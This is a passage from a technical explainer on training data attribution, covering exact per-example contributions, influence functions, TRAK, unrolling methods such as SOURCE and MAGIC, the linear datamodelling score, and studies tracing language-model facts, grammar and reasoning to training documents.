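This is consistent with the idea that the network was fitting each problem separately. The decoder's part of the kernel is the dot product of two problems' hidden activities, which is rarely zero, so fitting one problem will usually change the outputs for many others. During memorisation these side effects don't help, because they cancel out or push towards wrong answers.

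The broad influence is harder to interpret because the plots add up the contributions to all the possible answers. Training on a problem raises the score of its correct answer and lowers the scores of the others. If the outputs are these raw scores, the changes made through the decoder add up to exactly zero under plain gradient descent. Whatever is left in the plots would come from the way AdamW rescales the updates. Plotting only the contributions to the correct answer would avoid this problem.

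After memorisation, a cyclic pattern became clear. At first, a training problem contributed strongly to a prediction when their answers differed by roughly a multiple of 2. Later, this spacing grew. Eichin and colleagues found the first signs of cyclic structure at steps 450–500, before training accuracy had levelled off, so the network seems to have begun learning shared structure while it was still memorising.

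They also compared test problems by the contributions behind their predictions. Two problems counted as similar if the same training examples contributed to both in the same way, through the same parameters. Late in training, a single wave that repeats every 113 described these similarities well. Its coefficient was 0.112, and the next largest was 0.008. The repetition alone is weak evidence, since any network that treats problems with the same answer alike would produce it. The wave's smooth shape is more interesting because it means neighbouring answers had similar contributions, as if the answers were arranged on a circle.

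We would expect a circle from the trigonometric circuit, but we can't tell from the pattern how the network calculates. Nanda and colleagues had to examine individual neurons to find the trigonometric identities, and delete frequencies to show that the network depended on those frequencies.

### Transplanting layers

The peaks in the middle layers suggest that later generalisation depended on these layers, but a layer can change a lot without being needed. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and first linear layer from the trained network into a new one, set the other parameters randomly, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect on average over five runs. Layers taken from step 1,539 also led to rapid generalisation, though the final accuracy was slightly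 lower.

The researchers also did the reverse, putting the finished embedding, second linear layer and decoder into copies of the network saved earlier in training. This improved accuracy by over 15% and made the errors less cyclic. Other combinations of layers made accuracy worse. The earlier copies must already have had middle layers that worked well enough with the finished outer ones.

These interventions, not the contributions, support the causal claim that what the middle layers learn makes fast generalisation possible. The researchers describe the contributions as statistical, not causal, and in a separate test on image classifiers the contributions poorly predicted the effects of removing training examples.

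The faster generalisation could still be due to the size of the transplanted weights rather than their structure, since a transplant copies both and the size of a network's initial weights can affect whether it groks. Shuffling the weights within the transplanted layers would test this, because it keeps their size but destroys what they have learned. If the shuffled layers didn't speed up generalisation, the structure would have to be responsible.

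The contributions helped us choose which layers to transplant, but in a network this small we could find the important layers without them. If we count the two halves of the attention layer separately, the network has six parts, so there are only 64 combinations to try. The contributions would be more useful in a large network, where trying every combination is impossible.

### Influence that changes sign

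Eichin and colleagues saw the cyclic pattern develop because they looked at short stretches of training. A total over the whole run could have hidden it, especially if an example helps a prediction at one stage and harms it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence can reverse in this way.

Their measure of influence is the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues with its sign reversed, computed at many points in training. Suppose that, under the small random changes to the parameters that this kernel uses, the network has probability π of being in one type of solution and 1 − π of being in another. The covariance of the losses on examples i and j is then

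$$\text{average covariance within each solution} \; + \; \pi(1-\pi)\, d_i\, d_j,$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two solutions in the expected loss on example i. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. Influence can therefore peak while a network is moving from one solution to the other, most strongly between examples on which the two solutions disagree. For grokking, these should be the test problems, because both solutions fit the training problems. Lee and colleagues did not test this case.

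They trained a small two-layer linear network to list the features of eight animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then individual species such as dogs and cats. While it was learning what animals have in common, training on the dog also improved its output for the sparrow. Once it was learning how mammals differ from birds, training on the dog made that output worse. Retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training showed a similar pattern.

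Another experiment removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The experiment measured the cat's loss only during those 100 passes, so it shows the dog's immediate effect at each stage but not how a temporary removal changes the finished network.

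If we add up an example's effects over the whole run, the helpful and harmful periods can cancel. Lee and colleagues raise this as a concern about methods that sum over the training path. The total may still correctly measure the example's combined effect, but it can be close to zero for an example that mattered a great deal at two different stages. With the exact formula, we can still see both effects by calculating the sum for each stage separately.

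The timing of influence also matters in language models. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model from the Pythia family and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first, so the model could predict the second half only by looking back and copying. The influence between repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply as the model developed induction heads, the attention components that do this copying, but hardly changed for the parts that weren't repeated. They then gave text with repeated patterns extra weight at different points in training. The extra weight sped up the development of induction heads much more when it came just as the heads began to form than when it came earlier.

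## Contribution compared with the effect of removing an example

Contributions account exactly for one training run. Removing an example creates a different run, in which the other examples may contribute different amounts. In the ten-example case, subtracting the mislabelled example's contribution from the final prediction would give 2.455, but retraining without the example gives 0.9.

| | Original run | Run without the mislabelled example |
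|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the mislabelled example | −1.727 | none |
| Contribution of each correct example | 0.273 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | 0.727 | 0.9 |

When the model no longer has to fit the wrong label, the residuals of the nine correct examples shrink much sooner, so their total contribution falls from 2.455 to 0.9. This drop cancels nine tenths of the expected rise.

The formula that linked an example's self-contribution to its removal extends to any input x, under the same conditions (a fixed kernel, squared error and a perfect fit). Let aᵢ be the residual of example i added up over training. Then

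$$C_i(x) = a_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad f(x) - f_{-i}(x) = a_i\left[K(x, x_i) - \hat K_{-i}(x, x_i)\right].$$

Here f₋ᵢ is the network trained without example i, and K̂₋ᵢ is the part of the kernel value that the other examples can reproduce. We compute K̂₋ᵢ by training on the other examples, using their kernel values with xᵢ as labels, and taking the prediction for x. In this case K is 0.5 and K̂₋ᵢ is 0.45, so only a tenth of the contribution remains.

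The fraction varies from one pair of inputs to the next, so we can't correct contributions by rescaling them all by the same factor. For the test input that closely resembled the mislabelled example, with a kernel value of 0.9, removing that example has half the effect its contribution suggests. For the same input, removing one of the correct examples has only a fiftieth of the effect its contribution suggests.

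The sum of all the contributions exactly equals the effect of removing the whole training set, because a network with no training data stays at its initial output (if there is no weight decay). That sum is 0.727 here, while the effects of removing the ten examples one at a time add up to 0.073.

### Following a change through later steps

TracIn is the closest of the common attribution methods to the path formula. For a test example z, a training example zᵢ and saved checkpoints c, its score is

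$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i, z) = \sum_c \epsilon_c\, \nabla_w \ell(w_c, z_i) \cdot \nabla_w \ell(w_c, z).$$

In practice, researchers use few checkpoints. On one language-modelling task, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses six per run and averages the scores over ten runs. Even with a checkpoint at every step, TracIn would measure only the immediate effect of each update and leave out how that update changes later ones.

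Suppose we train a network on two identical good mangoes, one after the other. Its output starts at 0, the label is 1, and each step closes half of the remaining gap. The output rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so the copies contribute 0.5 and 0.25. Removing either copy leaves the final output at 0.5, which is 0.25 lower. The first copy added 0.5 directly, but it also reduced the second copy's contribution from 0.5 to 0.25.

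Unrolling methods calculate this knock-on effect. They give each example a weight qᵢ, normally 1, which multiplies its loss, and differentiate the final output with respect to that weight. For gradient descent with T steps,

$$\frac{\partial f_{w_T}(x)}{\partial q_i} = -\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \nabla_w f_{w_T}(x)^\top\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\; \epsilon\, \nabla_w \ell_i(w_s), \qquad J_u = I - \epsilon H_u.$$

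H_u is the Hessian of the training loss at step u. Each factor J describes how one later step shrinks or enlarges an earlier change in the parameters. For the two mangoes J is 0.5, which correctly gives 0.25 for both copies. For a model with a fixed kernel, replacing every J with the identity would give back the contributions. HYDRA, an earlier method, made this simplification, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that an accurate approximation of the Hessians was important for good attribution.

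Exact unrolling used to be too expensive for large networks. The largest one that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the training path into a few segments and uses a handful of checkpoints to estimate an average gradient and an average Hessian for each. Along a direction where the average Hessian has eigenvalue σ, a segment of n steps multiplies the example's gradient by

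$$\frac{1 - e^{-\epsilon n \sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and every later segment multiplies the result by e^(−εnσ), with its own values of ε, n and σ. Changes along sharply curved directions therefore fade, because later training corrects them, while changes along flat directions survive. This is the same fraction that described how far a network with a fixed kernel had learned a direction.

SOURCE can also handle training in several stages. Bae and colleagues tested this by training a network on one set of images and then another, and used SOURCE to attribute the final predictions to the first set alone. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on all their tasks.

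### Influence functions and small reweightings

If a segment is very long, the fraction approaches 1/σ, and the result is close to an influence function. Statisticians developed influence functions decades ago, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They describe how the minimum of the loss would move if one example had slightly less weight. For the mean loss over N examples, the estimated change in the output after removing example i is

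$$\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_w f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell_i(w).$$

All the quantities come from the end of training, so the method needs no checkpoints. The standard derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a better justification by proving that the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions, if training settles quickly enough into a local minimum and some other conditions hold. In a regression test, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training.

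The effect of slightly reweighting an example can still predict poorly what happens when the example is removed completely. In the ten-example case, we can stop training at different times and compare the predicted rise in the test output with the actual rise.

| Training stops at time | Contribution of the wrong example | Rise predicted from a small reweighting | Actual rise when we remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
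| 0.2 | −0.123 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 1 | −0.636 | 0.107 | 0.170 |
| 3 | −1.326 | 0.040 | 0.173 |
| End | −1.727 | 0 | 0.173 |

The reweighting estimate is good early in training and then falls to zero. A network that trains for long enough fits the wrong label perfectly whether the example's weight is 1 or 0.9, so changing the weight slightly has no effect on the final prediction. The prediction changes only when the weight is set to zero. This limitation matters less for ordinary classifiers, whose usual loss never reaches exactly zero, but it shows that an exact derivative may not accurately predict the effect of removing an example.

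Influence functions also require multiplying by the inverse of a Hessian that is far too large to compute. Researchers often approximate it with EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC method. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start from EK-FAC and improve the result over a few hundred iterations. Their method, ASTRA, predicted the effects of retraining a convolutional network much better. They also found that good estimates depend on directions of low curvature, which a calculation with few iterations tends to miss. Some of the poor reputation of influence functions is therefore due to rough approximations of the formula rather than the formula itself.

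### A linearised network

TRAK replaces the network with a simpler model for which statisticians already know how to estimate removal. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the output near the final parameters w* by

$$\hat f_w(x) = f_{w^*}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w^*}(x) \cdot (w - w^*).$$

This is a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients, so a binary classifier becomes a logistic regression. There are too many gradient entries to work with directly, and TRAK compresses them into a much shorter list φ by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. For logistic regression, the standard estimate of f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) for a training example with a positive label is

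$$\frac{\phi(x)^\top A^{-1} \phi_i}{1 - p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top A^{-1} \phi_i}\,(1 - p_i), \qquad A = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)\, \phi_j \phi_j^\top.$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of example i. The sign flips for a negative label. Without A⁻¹, the numerator would be a tangent-kernel value at the end of training. A⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many training examples share, since other examples can stand in for the missing one along those directions. The denominator corrects for the difference between reducing an example's weight slightly and leaving it out.

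TRAK also averages over several trained networks. Park and colleagues found it 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods of similar accuracy, most of which involve retraining thousands of networks. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), linearising introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy this separation. The paper's formal results apply only when there are fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most of the networks discussed so far.

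### The linear datamodelling score

To compare such methods, Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The procedure for one test input is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each with the same share of the examples.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for the test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
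4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the recorded and the predicted outputs, which compares only their order.

The LDS for a test set is the average of its inputs' scores. A score of 1 means the predicted order is always right, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

We train the linear mango model on three good mangoes. Two are identical, with colour 1 and softness 0, and the third has colour 0 and softness 1. For a new mango with colour 1 and softness 0.4, the trained model outputs 1.4. The identical mangoes each contribute 0.5 to this output, and the third contributes 0.4.

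| Mango left out | Output after retraining | Sum of the remaining contributions |
|---|---|---|
| One of the identical pair | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| The other of the pair | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| The soft one | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The contributions rank the outputs in exactly the reverse order, so the LDS is −1, even though the contributions add up exactly to the original model's output.

An LDS can also make a method look more accurate than it is. If we retrain on random halves of the ten-example set, the output is 0.5 when the half includes the mislabelled example and 0.833 when it doesn't. The contributions predict −0.636 and 1.364. The predicted order is always right, so the LDS is 1, but the predicted difference is six times too large. A high LDS shows that a method ranks training sets well, but the size of its predictions needs a separate check.

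### The best scores so far

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the unrolled derivative exactly for large networks. It works backwards through the training run from the final output, loading or recomputing the optimiser's state at each step. Every test input needs its own backward pass, which in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. In their tests, the predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute size.

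Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Measuring the influence of the training data on a weighted mixture of test inputs takes one backward pass, the same as for a single input. Their method, SPELL, measures the influence on a small number of mixtures and uses the results to estimate the influence on each input.

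| Method | Networks and data | Share removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning data only | 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning data only | 5% | 0.996 |
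| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 test images | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.45 |
| ASTRA, one network | Several tasks | varies | About 0.5 |
| ASTRA, averaged over networks | Several tasks | varies | Often about 0.6 |

The MAGIC and SPELL figures come from retraining with the same initial parameters and data order, which removes chance from the comparison, so we can't compare them directly with the ASTRA figures. But TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment, so following a change through the whole run makes a large difference.

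MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard training setups don't. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and use the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

Its accuracy also falls as the share of removed data grows, because it assumes that the effects of removing several examples add up. In the example of two mangoes seen one after the other, the final output is

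$$\frac{q_1}{2} + \frac{q_2}{2} - \frac{q_1 q_2}{4}.$$

Removing one copy lowers the output by 0.25, as the derivative predicts. Removing both lowers it by 0.75, but the two predictions add up to only 0.5. The error comes from the product term, which represents the overlap between the copies. Random subsets rarely leave out all the near-duplicates of an example, so a high LDS is little evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing them all.

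Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes the same criticism of additive methods and proposes keeping the higher-order terms. The method trains on weights perturbed in random directions and records higher derivatives. Gunn proved that the error can be made as small as we like if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, but has so far checked that assumption only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model. Storage grows with one over the square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.01 could mean storing on the order of 10,000 models.

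### Testing exact contributions against retraining

Eichin and colleagues tested the contributions from *ExPLAIND* in the same way, retraining their cat-and-dog classifier on random halves of its dataset, CIFAR-2. The contributions had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and a single-network version of TRAK. All three scores are close to chance, and the difference of 0.01 is too small to favour any of the methods.

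The small MNIST network was retrained on 1,000 random subsets at each of six sizes, from 50% to 99.9% of the training data. The contributions scored about as well as TracIn at every size. TRAK scored higher than both except when only 0.1% of the data was missing, where the contributions scored highest.

The similarity to TracIn makes sense, because neither method accounts for how other examples would respond to a removal.

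Eichin and colleagues reply that they did not design the contributions to predict retraining. They say the contributions describe a specific run, while the LDS measures the effect of data on the average run. This is a fair account of the contributions' purpose, but it explains only part of the low scores. The ten-example case involves no randomness, and the contribution of the wrong label is still ten times its effect on the prediction. MAGIC's scores are also specific to one run, yet they predict what that run would have done with other data.

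Computing the LDS of the contributions with the initial parameters and data order held fixed would directly test why it was 0.06. If it rose to near MAGIC's level, the main explanation would be chance differences between training runs. If it stayed low, the main explanation would be that the contributions leave out how the other examples respond to a removal.

### Chance and the order of the data

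Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ about retraining into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The average is over initial parameters and data order. The variance is the part due to chance, which no attribution method can reduce.

This variance also limits the LDS. Suppose the choice of subset causes a variance V_d in the outputs and chance causes a variance V_c. If we average the outputs of R retrained networks per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average output has an ordinary correlation of only

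$$\sqrt{\frac{V_d}{V_d + V_c / R}}$$

with the results. If chance causes 99 times as much variance as the data, this limit is 0.1 with one network per subset and 0.22 with five. Bae and colleagues retrained at least five times per subset for this reason. Low scores for every method in an experiment, as on CIFAR-2, may therefore say more about the noise than about the methods.

The problem is worst for single examples. Removing one photograph from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution of possible networks, so detecting the change takes many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and show that common methods can predict the distribution of outputs after such a removal.

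They also argue that it is worth predicting how much the outputs of different runs vary, as well as their average. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread much further apart. An LDS based on averages would rank that second point as unimportant, even though it kept the networks' predictions close together.

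The order of the data affects contributions more than it affects removal. In the example of two identical mangoes, whichever copy comes first contributes 0.5 and the other 0.25, but removing either has the same effect. A large contribution may therefore mean only that an example came before others like it. SOURCE averages over the order of examples within a segment, whereas MAGIC follows the actual order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) therefore warns that a MAGIC score describes only the run that produced it, and that rankings of the training data may not carry over to a run with a different random seed.

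### Which score to use

Contributions describe what happened during training, so they are the right measure for finding out when a network acquired a behaviour, through which layers, and from which updates. They can also show that a group of examples drove the learning even if each example was replaceable.

We need an unrolled score for an existing model's own run to find out whether that model would have made the same mistake without a particular document. MAGIC suits this best when there are only a few outputs to explain. Scores averaged over several runs are more useful for choosing the next model's data, because that model will have new initial parameters and a new data order. These scores can come from SOURCE, TRAK, influence functions or repeated MAGIC calculations.

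Gunn's example of an artist whose work is in the training data is harder. To learn whether a model could have produced a similar picture without that work, we have to consider removing all of it at once. The pictures may be so alike that removing any single one has no effect, so if we add up their separate removal effects, we could wrongly conclude that the whole collection had no effect. Retraining without the collection is the most reliable test, if it is feasible.

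## Memorised text and learned procedures in language models

Retraining a large language model to trace each output would be far too expensive, so researchers rely on attribution scores for existing models. They have applied the exact path formula to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but in a form that doesn't separate individual texts. Most studies that trace outputs to documents use influence functions, which need only the finished model.

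### Exact contributions in EuroLLM

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin and colleagues applied the formula to EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens. At each of 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training, they drew a fresh batch of 3,072 sequences in 35 languages, mixed in the same way as the original batches, and performed a single update. The update changed the loss on a separate batch, and they divided this change among the model's parameters, averaging the gradient at 100 points along the update.

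The batch changed the loss by −6.05 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and the sums reproduced this with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, less than a hundredth of a percent of the change. The calculation took about 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

This accuracy applies to the 37 simulated updates, a tiny sample of the training path. Training on 4 trillion tokens takes roughly 318,000 updates, since each batch has 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 12.6 million tokens. Together, the simulated updates lower the loss by about 0.02, whereas a language model's loss usually falls by several units during training.

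In the sample, most of the improvement at first came through the MLP layers, which process each token separately. After about step 60,000, the attention layers and the lower and intermediate layers became more important. Around the same point, weight decay on the output embeddings stopped lowering the loss and began to raise it. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations and later learns to integrate context. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't test it with anything like the layer transplants they used on the grokking network.

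The study doesn't show which texts the model learned particular things from. To save computation, the researchers summed the gradients within each batch, so the contributions of single sequences aren't available. They also used different sequences from the ones EuroLLM was trained on at those steps. Attributing an output to documents would require the original batches and a separate dot product for every sequence. The same group's Pythia experiments came closer by inserting chosen passages into simulated updates, but they measured each passage's effect only on the model's loss on that same passage.

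Influence functions also become impractical for some models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the inverse Hessian they require is intractable at its models' scale, and instead retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to that of an output. This can find a likely source, but it doesn't measure whether the model learned anything from it.

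### Facts and the sentences that state them

Of all a model's outputs, answers to factual questions seem the most likely to depend on a few documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training GPT-2-type models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that support certain facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both Paris and France. If one of a fact's two names was uncommon, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that name. For each fact that only the model trained on the full corpus had learned, they then ranked about 5 million training sentences by their influence on it.

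In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences according to K-FAC mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. The best of the three methods tested reached only 26% for sentences with both names. This is partly because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

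Removing the supporting sentences had less effect than expected. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the corpus had at least ten supporting sentences. Retraining without those sentences eliminated only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual names. Because the test was multiple choice, the model may also have guessed from related facts or from which answers are common. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model learned it from a sentence that states it.

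Invented facts remove this uncertainty, because a model can learn them only from the documents that the researchers wrote. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a benchmark in which Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, learned made-up functions that each return a constant value. TRAK recovered the right document about 90% of the time when the model learned each function from one document, but it recovered less than 10% of the right documents when there were 50 differently worded ones per function. The recovery rate for EK-FAC influence functions fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because the invented function names were distinctive.

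One cause of these failures is the loss function. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a token's gradient shrinks with its residual, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. Once the model predicts an answer confidently, the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to its document's gradient. Averaging over the whole document then mixes that small contribution with the scores of uninformative tokens. In one test, plain gradient dot products recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100%. A ranking can therefore look diffuse even when the model learned a fact from a small, identifiable set of documents.

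A sum over the whole training path would include the steps at which the residual was still large, but a sum over a few checkpoints may miss them. TracIn and SOURCE both use several checkpoints, and each recovered less than 35% of the documents on the invented functions.

### Grammar learned from indirect examples

The clearest evidence from retraining that language models learn structure from many loosely related texts comes from a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on a model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained a new model.

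In one of the phenomena, a word such as "themselves" must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which shows the same agreement without a relative clause, was among the most influential indirect examples in all five of the original models.

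Removing the indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for every phenomenon and all five sets of initial parameters. The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for these comparisons, which included two further controls:

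- Removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 had chosen for their shared vocabulary did less damage, so word overlap doesn't explain the result.
- Removing the indirect examples for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on any other by only 0.3. The sentences were therefore not just useful training text in general.

The influential sentences also met the structural conditions for their phenomenon, such as having a particular type of clause, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Related phenomena shared more of these influential sentences (11.7%) than unrelated ones did (5.8%).

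This is good evidence that influence spread over tens of thousands of sentences can reflect shared structure that the model uses, but the test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used to compute influence, so part of the damage may be specific to those templates. The largest losses were also mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned, and nobody checked by hand how many direct examples the filters missed.

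The results also vary between grammatical phenomena. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at four, and found that direct examples of the phenomenon made up as much as 86% of the top ten sentences for one but at most 30% for reflexives like "himself". Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself".

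### Facts and reasoning in larger models

The idea that language models recall facts from specific documents but reason with general procedures comes from two earlier studies of much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million training sequences.

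For larger models, influential texts resembled the query in more abstract ways. One query was a school mathematics problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. One influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about the clips that hold up an elevator, while one for the largest explained how to calculate the average number of friends in a group. For simple facts, the 100 most influential texts often contained the information needed, whatever the model's size.

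Grosse and colleagues found that no single text dominated any of the outputs they examined. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They concluded that typical outputs do not come from direct memorisation of a handful of sequences.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how language models answer factual and reasoning questions. They took two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential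 documents for the answer.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The top documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others. There was no such correlation between most factual questions.

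The contrast is real, but the evidence for the factual half is weaker than it seems. In the larger model, the answer was missing from the top 500 documents for 70% of the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues point out that these questions were often obscure (one was about when a particular library opened) and that the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data. They also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. Even so, the later experiments with GPT-2-type models suggest that influence functions often rank texts about the right people or places above texts that state the fact.

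The missing answers to reasoning questions are also hard to interpret. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents outside the top 500. A step such as 7 − 4 = 3 must occur in a huge number of documents, so no single one would have much influence even if the model had memorised the answer. The model also predicts the 3 with near certainty, which shrinks that token's gradient. We would therefore expect these documents to rank low whether the model calculates the answer or recalls it.

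The slope questions are more informative because few documents state the slope between two particular points. The search found very few answers to these questions anywhere, while documents showing the method ranked highly. This supports the claim about procedures better than the low ranks of the arithmetic answers do.

### Spread-out influence and general methods

An output that depends a little on many documents does not by itself show that the model has learned a general method. A small calculation shows that influence is also spread across many documents when the model has seen the same text many times.

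Suppose one model trains on 100 copies of a sentence, and another trains on 100 different problems that share a method. Both models have a fixed kernel, start with an output of zero and train with squared error on labels of 1. The kernel value between any two copies of the sentence is 1. Each problem has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other problem, including any new problem of the same kind. We trace the first model's output for the sentence and the second model's output for a new problem.

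| | 100 copies of a sentence | 100 different problems |
|---|---|---|
| Output we trace | 1 | 0.990 |
| Contribution of each training example | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Fall in the output if we remove one example | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Output for another new input | 0 (an unrelated sentence) | 0.990 (another new problem) |

The contributions are spread just as evenly in one model as in the other, and removing a single example makes almost no difference in either. Only the last row distinguishes memorisation from a general method, and it comes from testing the model on a new input, not from the attribution scores for the original output.

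To check their method, Grosse and colleagues asked language models to complete six famous passages, including the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential texts for these passages all contained nearly identical copies, so influence functions can detect obvious memorisation. But for the Tolstoy line, the highest influence of any text on the largest model was only 0.009, which means that one more copy would make the completion about 0.9% more likely. A text about calculating averages had an influence of 0.081 on the clips problem. These scores aren't adjusted for length, and the clips answer is much longer, so comparing them doesn't show which output depends more on individual texts. The Tolstoy score does show that a small influence per document is no evidence against memorisation. The memorised quotation was identifiable from the content of the most influential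 texts.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) raises a related problem with boilerplate, the standard phrases that recur across many documents. It says that memorisation should concentrate support on a few sources, while both boilerplate and broad generalisation should spread it. The Tolstoy line suggests that memorisation concentrates support only when the memorised text appears in few places.

The measurements by Ruis and colleagues also don't support a simple link between spread and reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Yet in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, so by that measure reasoning was less spread out. The researchers suggest that a model may need to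 see a fact many times to memorise it, but say the difference could also be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

Ruis and colleagues base their case for procedures mainly on the correlations between questions, but a shared format could also produce those correlations. If every slope question leads to an answer laid out in numbered steps, documents with numbered steps might influence all of them. To test this, they repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Most of the correlations disappeared, which rules out superficial similarity as the whole explanation. They still found that the format of the reasoning steps seemed to drive some of the correlation.

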